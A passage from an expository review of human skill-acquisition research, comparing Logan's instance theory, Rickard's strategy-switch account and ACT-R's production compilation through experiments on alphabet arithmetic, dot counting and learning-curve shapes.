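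He used data from alphabet arithmetic and from an experiment by Lassaline and Logan in which four people reported how many dots were on a screen. Each screen showed 6 to 11 dots in one of 30 patterns, and each person saw every pattern 192 times over 12 sessions. For each stage of practice, he looked at all the reaction times, from fastest to slowest.

Power functions fitted the fast, typical and slow responses. In dot counting, requiring the functions to share one exponent raised the typical error of the fit only from 75 to 81 milliseconds. An equation with just three parameters described the 120 data points for each number of dots reasonably well, with a typical error of about 148 milliseconds. That error fell to 51 milliseconds when Logan left out the first four sessions, in which people were probably still counting on many trials.

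The predicted link between the two shapes held up less well. If the theory is right, k should equal 1 divided by the exponent of the learning curve. In alphabet arithmetic, the learning curves implied a k of about 1.50, but the distributions gave 1.20, a statistically significant difference. In dot counting, the figures were 1.44 and 1.01. Logan counted the second result in the theory's favour because the difference was not significant. But this difference was larger than the one in alphabet arithmetic, and he had only six pairs of values to compare, so the lack of significance is weak support.

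Logan suspected that variation in how long people take to see the display and press a key had distorted the estimates. He could reproduce the pattern of errors by adding such variation to simulations, but he had searched for suitable values by hand and called his conclusions "highly speculative". On his evidence, the power law seems to extend from average times to whole distributions, but the exact link between the two shapes remains unproven.

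These data were hard to reconcile with two rival accounts. Anderson had proposed, also in 1992, that the firing times of rules follow an exponential distribution. The mean would then equal the standard deviation, but in real data it is typically three to five times as large. The other account held that people either calculate or remember on each trial and gradually come to remember more often. If remembering always took one second and calculating always took three, reaction times would not vary for someone who always used the same method, but would have a standard deviation of one second for someone who used each method half the time. This account therefore predicts that variability rises in the middle of practice before it falls. Compton and Logan had looked for this rise in 1991 and found evidence against it.

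### Counting, composition and what Logan conceded

Logan argued in 1988 that composition, the part of Anderson's theory that merges successive steps, does not fit counting, even though counting has many steps to merge. If people merged neighbouring steps, they should learn to count through the alphabet by twos, then by fours and so on. According to Logan, they count by ones until they switch to remembering the answers.

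Logan offered no separate test of this claim in 1988, though his participants reported counting one letter at a time. In Compton and Logan's experiment, people who were asked how they had just solved a problem reported counting 46% of the time in the first block of practice and 7% in the sixth. These reports support a switch if people can tell whether they have counted, but someone who counted very fast might not notice.

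Even if Logan is right about counting by twos, his argument applies only to composition. Someone who had acquired a rule just for A + 2 through proceduralization would also seem to switch from counting to remembering.

Logan did not think his theory covered all learning. He called the assumption that the algorithm never improves "unlikely to be true in general" and pointed to the small gain on new strings in his own first experiment. He thought Anderson's theory would do better where people learn general procedures, and that people can probably learn in more than one way. He compared choosing a theory to choosing a statistical test, which has to suit the data. He proposed using the instance theory as a null hypothesis, so that anyone who believed practice improves a process would have to show how much of the improvement memory did not explain.

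He also doubted that every apparent improvement in a method is a real improvement. A person who meets a new problem may remember an approach that worked on a similar one and switch to it. Her method would then be better, but only because she had retrieved an instance.

### What the theory predicts for a new item

In the 1988 theory, repeating an item produces the same trace each time, and a different item produces an entirely different trace. Traces of one item have no effect on the retrieval of another. The reaction time to an item that the person has met N times before is therefore

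RT = floor + the smallest of (A, T₁, T₂, …, T_N)

where A is the time the algorithm takes on this trial and each T is the time needed to retrieve one trace. For a new item N is zero, so there are no traces, and the reaction time is the floor plus A. The formula contains no term for the amount of practice with other items. However long a person has practised, a new item sends her back to the algorithm at its old speed.

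A beginner who counts at 450 milliseconds per letter takes about 3,250 milliseconds on a problem with an addend of 5. After thousands of trials with the letters A to J, she may answer those problems immediately, but P + 5 = U should still take her about 3,250 milliseconds. Getting used to the screen and the keys may save her a little time, but she should still need 450 milliseconds for each letter. She should also be as accurate as before, because she can still count.

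This prediction is more definite than Anderson's. If people count new problems much faster than they did as beginners, the strict instance theory is wrong. If they count at their old speed, the result fits both theories, since Anderson's also allows for poor transfer.

One difficulty with the prediction is that people may not divide the world into items as the experimenter does. Schneider and Fisk found in 1984 that people who had practised detecting some members of a category did well with new members, with transfer of 60 to 90%. Logan suggested that someone deciding whether a trout is a fish might store the trial as another encounter with a fish, not as a first encounter with a trout. This may well be right, but it weakens the test, since one could explain any good transfer afterwards by saying that the new item was not really new. *Testing instance models of face repetition priming* (2000)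 raises the same question. In its two experiments on recognizing faces, reaction times fell in the way Logan predicted, even when the photographs showed the faces in varying poses. An instance theory can explain this if people store encounters with a face, but not if they store encounters with a particular picture.

The dot-counting experiment tested this prediction. Each additional dot added 324 milliseconds to the reaction time at the start, but only 17 after practice. In a thirteenth session, the four participants saw new patterns, and Logan reports that the time added per dot rose to 233 milliseconds. Most of the gain had disappeared, which he took as evidence of item-specific learning. But about 30% of it remained, whereas the strict theory predicts a full return to 324. Getting used to the keys cannot explain this, because it would not reduce the time added by each dot. The participants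 may have become faster at counting, or the new patterns may have looked enough like the old ones for old memories to help, but the 1988 theory allows for neither.

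## 1991 to 2000, tests with new items and learning curves

Alphabet arithmetic gives a cleaner test of transfer than dot counting, where new patterns may resemble old ones. D + 3 and N + 3 require the same method but have different letters and answers.

### Practice on half the alphabet

Logan and Klapp gave each person twelve sessions of practice with ten letters, 5,760 trials in all. In the first session, each additional step in the count added 486 milliseconds to the reaction time. By the end of training it added only 45. Logan and Klapp also timed people reciting the alphabet, which took about 115 milliseconds per letter, so it seemed unlikely that the trained participants were still reciting letters to themselves. (Without the problems that had an addend of 5, the slope was still about 120 milliseconds, which became important in a later dispute over fast counting.)

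In a thirteenth session, people who had trained on A to J switched to K to T, and the others did the reverse. Logan reports that reaction times rose substantially and that the addend slope went back up to about 400 milliseconds.

If people had learned to count faster, the slope for the new letters should have stayed near 45, whereas if they had memorised answers, it should have gone back to 486. About 80% of the reduction in slope disappeared, so Logan and Klapp concluded that people had learned the particular problems they practised. The remaining 20% is too large for the strict theory, in which the algorithm never improves, but it suggests that any general improvement in counting was small.

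The result is also awkward for composition in Anderson's theory. If people had merged their counting steps in pairs, the slope for new letters should have fallen by roughly half, and Anderson thought composition could show up within a few problems. His theory can still explain the result if proceduralization tied the merged rules to particular letters.

Changing the letters leaves one gap in the argument. Counting through the alphabet depends on knowing which letter follows which, and people could have become faster at that for only some letters. Someone who trains on A to J with addends of up to 5 never counts past O. She might learn to count through B, C, D and E very quickly and still be slow at P, Q, R and S. The test with K to T would mostly not detect her improvement at counting.

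In another of Logan and Klapp's experiments, people were tested after training on the old problems, new problems that combined old letters with new digits, and problems in which both were new. Someone who has practised D + 3 and now has to solve D + 4 counts through E, F and G again before reaching H. If practice had made those steps faster, the slope should have been shallower for new problems with old letters than for those with new letters. Both slopes were steep, and they did not differ. This is better evidence for item-specific learning than the change of alphabet, because the new problems with old letters used parts of the alphabet that people had just been practising.

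### Similar items and the random walk

Logan's 1988 theory treats a new item as completely new, however much it looks like an old one. This is hard to believe for dot patterns, because a person who has seen a pattern 192 times will probably still recognize it if one dot moves by a millimetre. In 1997, Robert Nosofsky and Thomas Palmeri extended the theory so that memories of one item can help with another. Palmeri explains in *An Exemplar-Based Random Walk Model of Perceptual Categorization* that the model combines Logan's race with Nosofsky's earlier theory of how people sort objects into categories. An exemplar is a stored example, which Logan calls an instance.

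The model represents each item as a point in a space, where items that look more different to a person are further apart. The similarity s between two items falls exponentially with the distance d between them:

s = exp(−cd)

The constant c is the person's sensitivity to differences. Identical items have a similarity of 1. If c is 1, items at a distance of 1 have a similarity of 0.37, and items at a distance of 3 have a similarity of 0.05.

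When an item appears, all the exemplars race to be retrieved. Those more similar to the item have higher retrieval rates and usually arrive sooner, but a poor match sometimes wins. Each retrieval is only one step toward an answer, whereas in Logan's original theory the first retrieval decides it. Suppose a person has to choose between "seven" and "eight". Her running total starts at zero. Retrieving an exemplar stored with the answer "seven" adds one, and retrieving an "eight" subtracts one. The race then repeats until the total reaches a boundary. She answers "seven" at the upper boundary, such as +3, and "eight" at the lower one, −3. A total that moves up and down by chance like this is called a random walk.

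Let S₇ be the summed similarity of the item to all the "seven" exemplars and S₈ the sum for the "eight" exemplars. The next exemplar to arrive is a "seven" with probability

p = S₇ / (S₇ + S₈)

and the average wait for it is proportional to 1/(S₇ + S₈), leaving aside a constant for each step. With boundaries at +k and −k, the probability that the person ends up answering "seven" is

P("seven") = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

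Practice speeds responses in two ways. It adds exemplars, which shortens the wait for each retrieval, as in Logan's race. If most of the added exemplars have the right answer, the total also moves more directly toward the correct boundary and reaches it in fewer steps.

To see what this implies for new items, suppose someone has seen one seven-dot pattern ten times and one eight-dot pattern ten times, and the two patterns are a distance of 4 apart. Let c be 1, the boundaries be +3 and −3, and the average time to retrieve a single perfectly matching exemplar be one second.

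| Pattern on the screen | Distance from old seven-dot pattern | Distance from old eight-dot pattern | Average time to answer from memory | Chance of answering "seven" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The old seven-dot pattern | 0 | 4 | 0.3 s | over 99.9% |
| A close variant of it | 1 | 3 | 0.9 s | 99.8% |
| A pattern halfway between | 2 | 2 | 3.3 s | 50% |
| A pattern unlike either | 5 | 9 | 45 s | over 99.9% |

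A person can also count the dots. Lassaline and Logan's participants initially took 324 milliseconds per dot, so counting eight dots would take about 2.6 seconds. Memory would usually finish before counting for the close variant, but usually after it for the halfway pattern, and would have almost no chance of finishing first for the pattern unlike either. People should therefore respond faster to a new item the more closely it resembles items they have practised with the same answer.

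The model also predicts an error that the strict theory does not. Suppose the experimenter makes the close variant by adding one dot to an old seven-dot pattern. The variant has eight dots but looks very similar, so a person relying on memory will quickly answer "seven" almost every time. Under the strict theory, the variant has no traces in memory, so the person counts the dots and answers correctly. If people can draw on memories of similar items, then practice can make them worse at a new item when the most similar item in memory has a different answer.

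The constant c determines how far transfer reaches. If c is very large, similarity drops to almost nothing as soon as two items differ, and the model behaves like the strict theory. If c is small, practice on one item helps with many others. This flexibility is a weakness because a researcher who chooses c after seeing the data can explain a lot of transfer or very little. But c does not change the order of the similarities, so if people first rate how alike the patterns look, researchers can test the model's predictions about which new patterns will be easier.

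In *Exemplar Similarity and the Development of Automaticity* (1997), Palmeri trained participants on a version of Lassaline and Logan's dot-counting task. After several days, the number of dots no longer affected how long they took to respond. He then showed them new patterns, and the more a new pattern resembled a trained one, the more of the gain in speed carried over.

This helps to explain why 30% of the gain survived when Lassaline and Logan changed the patterns. If people had only become faster at counting dots, they should have been faster with all new patterns, whether or not the patterns resembled old ones. The effect of resemblance suggests that memories of the old patterns produced at least some of the gain, though counting may also have improved slightly.

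The model also works in tasks where there is nothing to count. Nosofsky and Alfonso-Reese (1999), in *Effects of similarity and practice on speeded classification response times and accuracies*, had people learn to sort objects into categories as fast as they could without making errors. The model fitted both the average response times and the accuracy for individual objects. Fitting both is harder than fitting speed alone, because the model must use the same similarities to explain which objects people classify slowly and which they get wrong. But a task with no algorithm can only test the memory side of Logan's theory, and provides little evidence about how people switch from working out an answer to remembering it.

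Logan later adopted similarity too. *An Instance Theory of Attention and Memory* (2002) combined his theory with the random walk and with a theory of how people select objects to attend to. He gave up the 1988 theory's strict rule that only identical items share traces, but kept the idea of separate instances.

### Sums that look alike

It is less clear what should count as similar in arithmetic. D + 3 and D + 4 share a letter and look much alike, yet Logan and Klapp found no sign that practice with a letter helped when the digit was new. One explanation, based on the random walk, is that the two problems have different answers, so a memory of one would push a person towards the wrong answer to the other. Any effect of their similarity should therefore be harmful.

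Rickard and Bourne (1996) proposed a simpler rule for arithmetic. They argued that after extended practice, any two problems that differ in even a single element are stored as completely separate memories. This applies to 4 × 7 and 7 × 6, and also to 4 × 7 = _ and 4 × _ = 28, even though the second pair involves the same three numbers. Under this rule, changes that keep the elements the same, such as writing a problem vertically instead of horizontally, make no difference. The rule is much closer to Logan's 1988 theory than to graded transfer. It also defines in advance what counts as an item, which Logan's theory had left partly open.

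An alphabet-arithmetic experiment by Rabinowitz and Goldberg, cited in Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997), gave some evidence against it. People who had practised the same problems repeatedly could use what they knew in both directions. If a person who has learned D + 3 = G can also use it to work backwards from G, the memory is not tied to one form of the question. The disagreement matters for transfer tests because a reversed problem is new on Rickard and Bourne's account but partly familiar on the other.

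### The break in Logan's curves

The experiments so far compare old items with new ones. Logan's theory also predicts that reaction times to the old items alone will follow a single smooth power function from the first trial to the last, but the alphabet-arithmetic data did not entirely fit this prediction.

The power functions fitted reasonably well for problems with addends of 2, 3 and 4, though they tended to be too high for the last few presentations. For true equations with an addend of 2, the fitted curve fell from about 2,440 milliseconds on the first presentation to about 910 on the seventy-second, with a typical error of 59 milliseconds. For true equations with an addend of 5, the typical error was 206 milliseconds. Logan noticed a break in the curve after about 24 presentations, at the end of the fourth session, after which people improved faster.

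Several participants explained to Logan that they had found the 5s the hardest and had set out to memorize them, often with some trick. Logan had done the same when he tried the task, using the names of psychologists. He remembered G + 5 = L by his own initials and A + 5 = F by A. F. Sanders. Knowing the 5s then made the 4s easier, because people could use the 5s as landmarks.

When Logan fitted one power function to the first 24 presentations and another to the rest, the typical error fell from 206 milliseconds to 90 for true equations and from 194 to 88 for false ones. But two curves nearly always fit better than one, and he chose the dividing point after looking at the data, so the improvement is weaker evidence for the break than the participants' reports are.

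Logan accepted that a strict version of his theory could not explain this, since it assumes that neither the algorithm nor the memory process changes. He suggested that people had moved from an inefficient way of remembering to a better one. He also pointed out that the break was just as bad for rival theories, because they predicted smooth power functions too. That is a fair reply to those theories, but not to one that predicts a break.

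The tricks also count slightly against the idea that storage is obligatory. In Logan's theory, a person who has attended to A + 5 = F a couple of dozen times already has that many traces of it, so it is not obvious why she should need to make a special effort. Logan can say that the traces she stored while counting were poor, since he never claimed that people store everything equally well. But if deliberate effort matters this much, the number of encounters is an incomplete guide to how much a person remembers.

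### Rickard's account of the switch

Rickard (1997), in *Bending the Power Law*, offered a theory that predicts the break. He agreed with Logan that people move from an algorithm to memory, but not that the two race on every trial. In Rickard's theory, retrieving something from memory takes attention, and a person can complete only one retrieval at a time. Each step of an algorithm is itself a retrieval. Working out 17 − 4, for example, means retrieving 13. A person can therefore begin recalling the final answer and begin the first step of the algorithm together, but can finish only one of them, and so must use one or the other from the start of each trial.

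His theory also replaces separate instances with a single memory of each problem that grows stronger with practice. Using the algorithm strengthens both the algorithm's links and the direct link from the problem to its answer, while remembering the answer strengthens only the direct link. Eventually the direct link is strong enough to be selected in the competition at the start of the trial, and the person stops calculating.

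Rickard showed that a single strength can produce a power function. He assumed that after n trials a link has strength

st = 1 − a^(n^r)

where a is slightly below 1 and r is about one half. Retrieval takes place in a series of short cycles. On each cycle, the answer's activation, meaning how close it is to coming to mind, closes a fraction st of the remaining distance to its maximum of 1. After i cycles the activation is therefore

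1 − (1 − st)^i = 1 − a^(i·n^r)

The person responds when activation reaches a threshold h. Setting the expression equal to h and solving for i gives

i = [log(1 − h) / log a] × n^(−r)

The part in brackets is a constant, so the number of cycles and the retrieval time are both power functions of practice. If r is one half, four times as much practice halves the time. Rickard treated each step of the algorithm in the same way, so the algorithm also gets faster along its own power function. As in Anderson's derivation, the power function follows mainly from an assumption about how something grows with practice. But because one growing strength can yield an exact power function, finding one gives no special support to separate traces.

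What Rickard's theory does not allow is a single power function for the whole of practice. If a person uses the algorithm on a proportion P of trials, the average reaction time is

RT = P × RT(algorithm) + (1 − P) × RT(retrieval)

Both reaction times on the right-hand side fall smoothly with practice. As P goes from 1 to 0 somewhere in the middle of practice, the average drops from the slow curve to the fast one. The overall curve should therefore bend, but each part should be a power function if one can separate the trials.

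### Pound arithmetic

Rickard tested this with an invented operation, written with the symbol #. To solve 4 # 17, one subtracts 4 from 17 to get 13, adds 1 to get 14, and adds 14 to 17 to get 31. In other problems the middle number was missing, as in 4 # _ = 31, and these needed four steps. Each student practised twelve problems, six of each type, 90 times each over five sessions. After a third of the problems, students reported on the computer whether they had used the taught method, remembered the answer or done something else.

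Eighteen of the nineteen students who completed the training switched from calculating to remembering. By about the 60th exposure, they reported remembering nearly every answer. The switch was often sudden. In 90 of the 216 student-problem pairs, the student reported calculating up to some point and remembering every time after it. In most of the others, only a few blocks separated the first report of remembering from the last report of calculating.

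A single power function did not fit the reaction times well. The fitted curve was too high by a second or more at the start of practice, and too high again at the end. The standard deviations fit even less well than the averages. Logan had predicted that the averages and standard deviations would share an exponent, but in sixteen of the eighteen students the curve for the average was steeper. The mean exponents were 0.505 for the averages and 0.435 for the standard deviations.

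Rickard then separated the trials on which students calculated from those on which they remembered. Within each set, reaction times followed a power function closely and the systematic errors disappeared. This is good support for his theory, though not as strong as it looks. By the usual statistical measure, the two theories fitted equally well, each explaining 94% of the variation, even though Rickard's had nine adjustable parameters and Logan's had five. Rickard also fitted the algorithm curve only to the period before the midpoint of the switch and the retrieval curve only to the period after it, because the problems that a person learns fastest switch first, which makes the early remembered trials unusually quick. The fits therefore leave out much of the period in which the two theories differ most.

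The nineteenth student never switched. He reported calculating almost every answer through all five sessions, and his reaction times followed a smooth power function with no bend. He was among the fastest at the start and the slowest of the nineteen by the end. He is only one person, but his results, unlike the averages, suggest that the bend in the other students' curves came from the switch. They also show that a person's algorithm can get faster with practice, which Logan's 1988 theory does not allow for.

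His improvement may still have been tied to the practised problems, since he encountered the same subtractions and additions 90 times each. Rickard's theory predicts this, because practising 4 # 17 strengthens 17 − 4 = 13 but does not help with a problem that needs 18 − 7.

### Old, reversed and new problems

At the end of the fifth session, Rickard gave the students a test that mixed practised problems with reversed and new ones. A student who had practised 4 # 17 = _ now also saw 4 # _ = 31. The students made errors on 2.4% of the practised problems, 25.0% of the reversed ones and 28.4% of the new ones. On the reversed and new problems, they mostly went back to calculating and were much slower. These two types of problem did not differ reliably in speed or accuracy, as Rickard and Bourne's rule about separate memories predicts. Logan's theory can also explain this if traces lead only from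 a question to its answer.

The high error rate is harder to explain. If practice leaves the algorithm untouched, as the strict instance theory assumes, the students should have done about as well on new problems after five sessions as they did in the first, when they made errors on only 10.9% of problems. Instead they made more than twice as many errors. They may have been out of practice, having hardly used the algorithm for some thirty blocks. They had also had an instruction sheet to refer to in the first session. Or the new problems may have reminded them of old problems with different answers, as the random walk would predict. The test could not separate these possibilities, but it suggests that people who come to rely on memory may get worse at using the original algorithm.

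Once new problems were mixed into the test, the students went back to calculating some of the answers they already knew. In Logan's theory, seeing a familiar problem is enough to retrieve its traces, and fast traces should win the race against calculation whatever the neighbouring problems are. The change is easier to explain if people choose a method at the start of each trial, influenced by what worked on recent ones.

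### Averages that no learner follows

Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort (2000) argued in *The Power Law Repealed* that the power law was mostly a product of averaging. Until then, both sides had assumed that it held, either across the whole of practice or within each part of it.

Suppose two people both start 1,000 milliseconds above their fastest possible time, and each improves along an exponential curve. The fast learner halves her excess time every two trials and the slow learner every twenty, so each trial removes 29% of the excess for the first and 3.4% for the second. In the average of their times, the first trial removes 16% of the excess. After twenty trials, nearly all the remaining excess is the slow learner's, so the next trial removes only about 3.5% of the average. The averaged curve therefore shows the shrinking fraction characteristic of a power function, even though each person's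 curve is exponential.

Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort collected 7,910 learning series from 475 people in 24 experiments and fitted both kinds of curve. The exponential fitted better than the power function in every set of data that had not gone through averaging, and averaging produced a bias towards the power function. They also proposed a formula that combines the two:

RT = A + B·e^(−αN)·N^(−β)

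With α at zero this is a power function, and with β at zero it is an exponential. When both are above zero, the fraction of the excess removed on each trial starts high and falls towards a constant rather than zero. This formula fitted better than a power function with an extra parameter for practice before the experiment.

This undermines the rule that a theory must be rejected if it doesn't yield the power law. Logan's theory is affected most, because his derivation gives a power function for a single item practised by one person, without averaging. If individual curves are really exponential, some assumption in the derivation is wrong. Anderson's theory would be easier to revise, because he could drop the assumption about working memory that he had added to avoid an exponential curve.

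The criticism applies less to Rickard's results, because he took the logarithm of each time before averaging. If every item followed an exponential curve towards a floor of zero, the averaged logarithms would still show an exponential. Real reaction times have floors above zero, so taking logarithms only partly avoids the problem.

An exponential can also fit better than a power function when neither describes how the person learned. Suppose a student takes six seconds on a problem for the first twenty trials, then switches to memory and takes a second and a half from then on. The exponential comes closer because it can spread the drop out more evenly, while a power function has to make most of its drop in the first few trials. Some of the exponential's advantage in individual data could therefore come from sudden switches in method. Testing this would require comparing both curves with a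 third that allows a jump, one item at a time.

### How far the shape of a curve can settle the dispute

The shape of a learning curve can rule out particular versions of a theory. A bend in the curve counts against any account in which one unchanging process operates throughout, and the student who kept calculating counts against an algorithm that never improves. The strict form of Logan's 1988 theory conflicts with both findings.

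But researchers cannot tell from a sudden drop what the person has switched to. She may be remembering the answer. Under Anderson's theory, practice may instead have gradually strengthened a narrow rule for A + 5, and she counted until the rule was strong enough to use. She may also have discovered a shortcut, as Logan's participants did when they used the 5s as landmarks for the 4s, and a shortcut can help with problems she has never practised.

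Smooth curves are no easier to interpret, since even an average of many people who each switch suddenly, at different times, can look smooth.

The curve is more useful for deciding when to run a transfer test. An experimenter could hold back some problems and give each person a few just before her reaction times drop and a few more just after. A person who has found a better method should be faster on the second set, but one who has started to remember answers, or to use rules that contain them, should not.

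## 1994 to 2016, ACT-R with both examples and compiled rules

By the mid-1990s Anderson had come to think that practice produces memories of solved problems as well as rules. In ACT-R, the theory that replaced ACT, a learner often starts from an example, such as a worked problem in a textbook, and solves new problems by analogy with it. With practice she acquires rules, but she also remembers the answers to problems she has solved, much as Logan proposed. Both the rules and the memories make her faster, so researchers can't tell from her speed alone how much each contributes.

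Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997), in *The Role of Examples and Rules in the Acquisition of a Cognitive Skill*, looked for signs that the same people used both remembered examples and rules. A production rule works only from its conditions to its action, so a rule for getting from A to B doesn't help someone get from B to A. They assumed that a memory containing both A and B would work equally well in either direction. It therefore suggests that people have formed rules if they improve more in the direction they practise, and that they remember the answers if they are faster on particular questions that keep coming up.

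### Practice in one direction

Participants first memorised eight sentences, each about a different sport. For example, they might learn that skydiving took place on Saturday at 5 p.m. and then on Monday at 4 p.m. The experimenters then explained that each sentence was an example of a rule. For skydiving, the second session was always two days later and one hour earlier. From then on, participants saw the day and time of one session and had to work out those of the other. If the first session was on Friday at 3 p.m., the correct answer was Sunday at 2 p.m.

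For half of the sports, people practised working out the second time from the first, and for the other half, the first from the second. Each day the experimenters also began testing two more sports in the opposite direction. When they reversed a sport late in the experiment, people had already practised it for several days in only one direction.

In the first experiment, 28 students practised for four days. By the last day, they were equally fast in both directions on the sports that the experimenters had reversed on the first two days. On the sports reversed later, they took 0.39 seconds longer in the new direction and made 2.8 percentage points more errors. The second experiment lasted five days, with 22 students and twice as many trials a day. On the last day, the difference in speed between the two directions was again close to zero for sports reversed early, but it was 0.60 seconds for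 those reversed on the last two days. This difference first appeared around the third day, after about 64 trials with each rule.

The second experiment also tested memory for answers. One question about each sport came up on a quarter of the trials, while the others did not recur within a day. These are the average times on the fifth day:

| Question | Practised direction | Opposite direction |
|---|---|---|
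| Repeated | 6.14 s | 6.51 s |
| Not repeated | 6.67 s | 6.93 s |

People were about half a second faster on the repeated questions and about a third of a second faster in the practised direction. They had forgotten 37% of the sentences they memorised on the first day, but they were getting only 3% of the questions wrong. So for many of the sports, they can no longer have been working by analogy with the original example.

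The table shows that direction mattered at least as much for the repeated questions as for the others. If people had simply remembered the answers to the repeated questions, direction should not have mattered there. Anderson and colleagues concluded that people often used a rule even when they had seen the question many times.

A third experiment, with 45 people, used stronger repetition. One group saw only two questions about each sport throughout, another saw questions that did not repeat within a day, and a third saw a mixture in which one question per sport came up half the time. In the mixed group, the gap between directions was 0.12 seconds for repeated questions and 0.33 seconds for the rest. A smaller gap for repeated questions was expected, but the effect of repetition on the gap was statistically reliable for errors and not for times.

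At the end, everyone answered questions that did not repeat. People who had practised with only two questions per sport took 11.2 seconds on average, compared with 9.6 for those who had practised with varied questions and 9.0 for the mixed group. Their error rate was 10%, compared with 4.0% and 4.5%. Errors varied widely between individuals, so this difference could have been due to chance. All three groups had applied the same eight rules for five days, so the slower times suggest that practice on a few items leaves people with a less general skill. Rabinowitz and Goldberg found the same in alphabet arithmetic, where people who had practised a small set of problems did worse on new ones.

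### Four ways to answer

Anderson and colleagues inferred that people came to use four methods, each faster than the one before:

1. At first they recall the memorised sentence, work out how its two times are related and apply the same relation to the new question.
2. After a few questions they can state the relation to themselves, for example "two days later and one hour earlier". They can use this statement in either direction.
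3. After about fifty applications they have a production rule for the sport, which works in the practised direction only.
4. When a question has come up often enough, they remember the answer.

These stages overlap, so a person might use a rule for one question and remember the answer to the next. The results are hard to reconcile with a theory in which memory for answers explains all the improvement, because the difference between directions grew as people got faster. Getting quicker at working out days of the week is not the whole explanation either, because people practised adding and subtracting one or two days equally often across the eight sports, which would have helped them in both directions.

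Memory for examples could still explain the difference without rules. People chose the day and the hour separately, and a week has only seven days. In the second experiment, each person answered about 120 non-repeated questions per sport in the practised direction, so they would have answered "Sunday" to a Friday skydiving question about 17 times, usually with a different hour. They may have remembered the day from earlier questions. If such memories lead only from a question to its answer, as Rickard's results with reversed problems suggest, they would favour the practised direction just as a rule would.

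Anderson and Fincham had some evidence against this, because they found in 1994 that people recalled the examples about equally well in either direction. But people had learned those examples as whole sentences, and memories of answers to one-way questions could be easier to recall in one direction. The experiments make a good case that people use more than one method, but they don't establish that the one-way method is a rule.

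### Why Anderson dropped knowledge compilation

Anderson also needed a new account of how rules form. According to Taatgen and Lee's *Production Compilation* (2003), he had abandoned knowledge compilation by 1998, when he published a book on ACT-R with Christian Lebiere. He lacked empirical evidence for it, and it caused what he called "computational misbehavior" in simulations. The mechanism had so many opportunities to form rules that it formed faulty ones, which could trap a simulation in an endless loop or make it stop too soon.

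Rules also tended to grow without limit. A rule that covers many steps has many conditions, and checking them all against memory can take more computation than the rule saves. Soar, the computer model that Newell built around chunking, had the same problem. Large rules were also psychologically implausible, because they let a simulation do in one step what people need several steps to do, however much they practice.

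In the 1990s ACT-R formed rules in a more restricted way, which Lebiere, Wallach and Taatgen describe in *ACT-R Symposium*. A person who had solved a problem by a complicated route could then set herself the goal of understanding how she had done it. When she finished, ACT-R turned that understanding into a rule. Forming a rule therefore required extra thinking, whereas Anderson's 1982 mechanism had formed rules as a by-product of doing the task.

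### How production compilation works

In 2002 Niels Taatgen and Anderson proposed production compilation, which again forms rules without extra effort. In his earlier theory, Anderson had separated composition, which merges successive rules, from proceduralization, which writes a fact into a rule. Production compilation always does both at once. It also follows ACT-R's strict limit of at most one retrieval from declarative memory per rule.

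Taatgen and Lee illustrate it with the sum of three numbers. The person starts with three general rules:

- Rule 1: IF the goal is to add three numbers, THEN try to retrieve the sum of the first two.
- Rule 2: IF the goal is to add three numbers and you have retrieved the sum of the first two, THEN try to retrieve the sum of that result and the third number.
- Rule 3: IF the goal is to add three numbers and you have retrieved the sum of that result and the third number, THEN give it as the answer.

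Suppose a person is adding 1, 2 and 3. Rule 1 starts a memory search for 1 + 2, which retrieves 3. Rule 2 starts a search for 3 + 3, which retrieves 6, and rule 3 gives 6 as the answer. The person has used three rules and retrieved two facts.

Under the 1982 theory, she could eventually have merged the three rules into one that adds any three numbers in a single step. The newer theory forbids this, because such a rule would have to retrieve two facts. When two rules merge, the fact that the person retrieved between them goes into the new rule, and she no longer has to retrieve it. Merging rules 1 and 2 uses up the fact that 1 + 2 = 3:

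- Rules 1 and 2 merged: IF the goal is to add 1, 2 and a third number, THEN try to retrieve the sum of 3 and the third number.

Merging rules 2 and 3 uses up the fact that 3 + 3 = 6:

- Rules 2 and 3 merged: IF the goal is to add three numbers, the third is 3 and you have retrieved 3 as the sum of the first two, THEN answer 6.

If the person keeps meeting the same sum, either of these can merge with the original rule that it does not yet include. Both routes end at the same place:

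- All three merged: IF the goal is to add 1, 2 and 3, THEN answer 6.

This last rule needs no retrieval, but it works for only one sum. The halfway rules also apply to some other sums. A person who has merged rules 1 and 2 should be faster at 1 + 2 + 7, even if she has never seen that sum, but no faster at 4 + 5 + 7. Taatgen and Lee expect people to form such narrow rules only for situations that come up often. They think people probably learn 1 + 2 + 3 this way, but not 9 + 3 + 4.

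Production compilation also answers Logan's objection that people who practise alphabet arithmetic never learn to count by twos. The theory doesn't allow a rule for jumping two places from any letter, because such a rule would have to retrieve two facts, the next letter and the one after it.

### Instructions, answers and the breadth of a rule

The same mechanism can produce much broader rules. Taatgen and Lee's main example is a simulated air traffic control task. A beginner has memorised an instruction that to land a plane she must first look at an area called Hold Level 1. She also knows that this area is at the bottom left of the screen. She acts on these facts with three general rules, which retrieve the next instruction, retrieve the location of the area it names and move her eyes there. After compilation she has a single rule: IF you have to land a plane, THEN look at the bottom left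 of the screen.

This rule has also absorbed two facts, but it works for every plane in the game, including ones the player has never seen, whereas the rule for 1, 2 and 3 works for only one sum. The mechanism suggests that a compiled rule's breadth depends on which facts it has absorbed, though Taatgen and Lee did not test this. A rule that has absorbed an instruction still applies to everything the instruction covers, while one that has absorbed the answer to a particular problem is as narrow as a memory of that problem.

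Alphabet arithmetic could produce either kind of rule, or something in between:

| Fact written into the rule | Resulting rule | Problems it would speed up |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction to count on from the letter | IF the problem is a letter plus a number, THEN start counting from that letter | All of them |
| E comes after D | IF you are counting and have reached D, THEN go on to E | Any whose count passes from D to E |
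| A + 2 = C | IF the problem is A + 2, THEN answer C | A + 2 |

A person could acquire all three rules from the same hour of practice. The rule in the top row would help her with new letters, but would save only a fixed amount of time at the start of each problem. She would still have to count, so the addend slope would stay as steep as before. The rule in the bottom row would remove the slope, but only for A + 2. Logan and Klapp found that practice flattened the slope for old problems and left it steep for new ones, which could mean that people stored instances or that they compiled answers into rules.

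Logan and Klapp also found that people counted no faster through practised letters than through new ones, which is evidence against the middle row. ACT-R could explain this if people began to remember whole answers before these smaller rules had time to develop, but the theory would then need to predict when people begin to remember them.

Another objection, which is partly true, is that a theory that allows both broad and narrow rules can fit any amount of transfer. The theory makes definite predictions once a researcher has specified a learner's starting rules and facts, because the mechanism then determines which rules can follow. But the researcher has to decide how the learner initially represents the task, and Taatgen and Lee acknowledge that their version of the air traffic instructions is only one of many possible interpretations.

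### The DC-10 on the short runway

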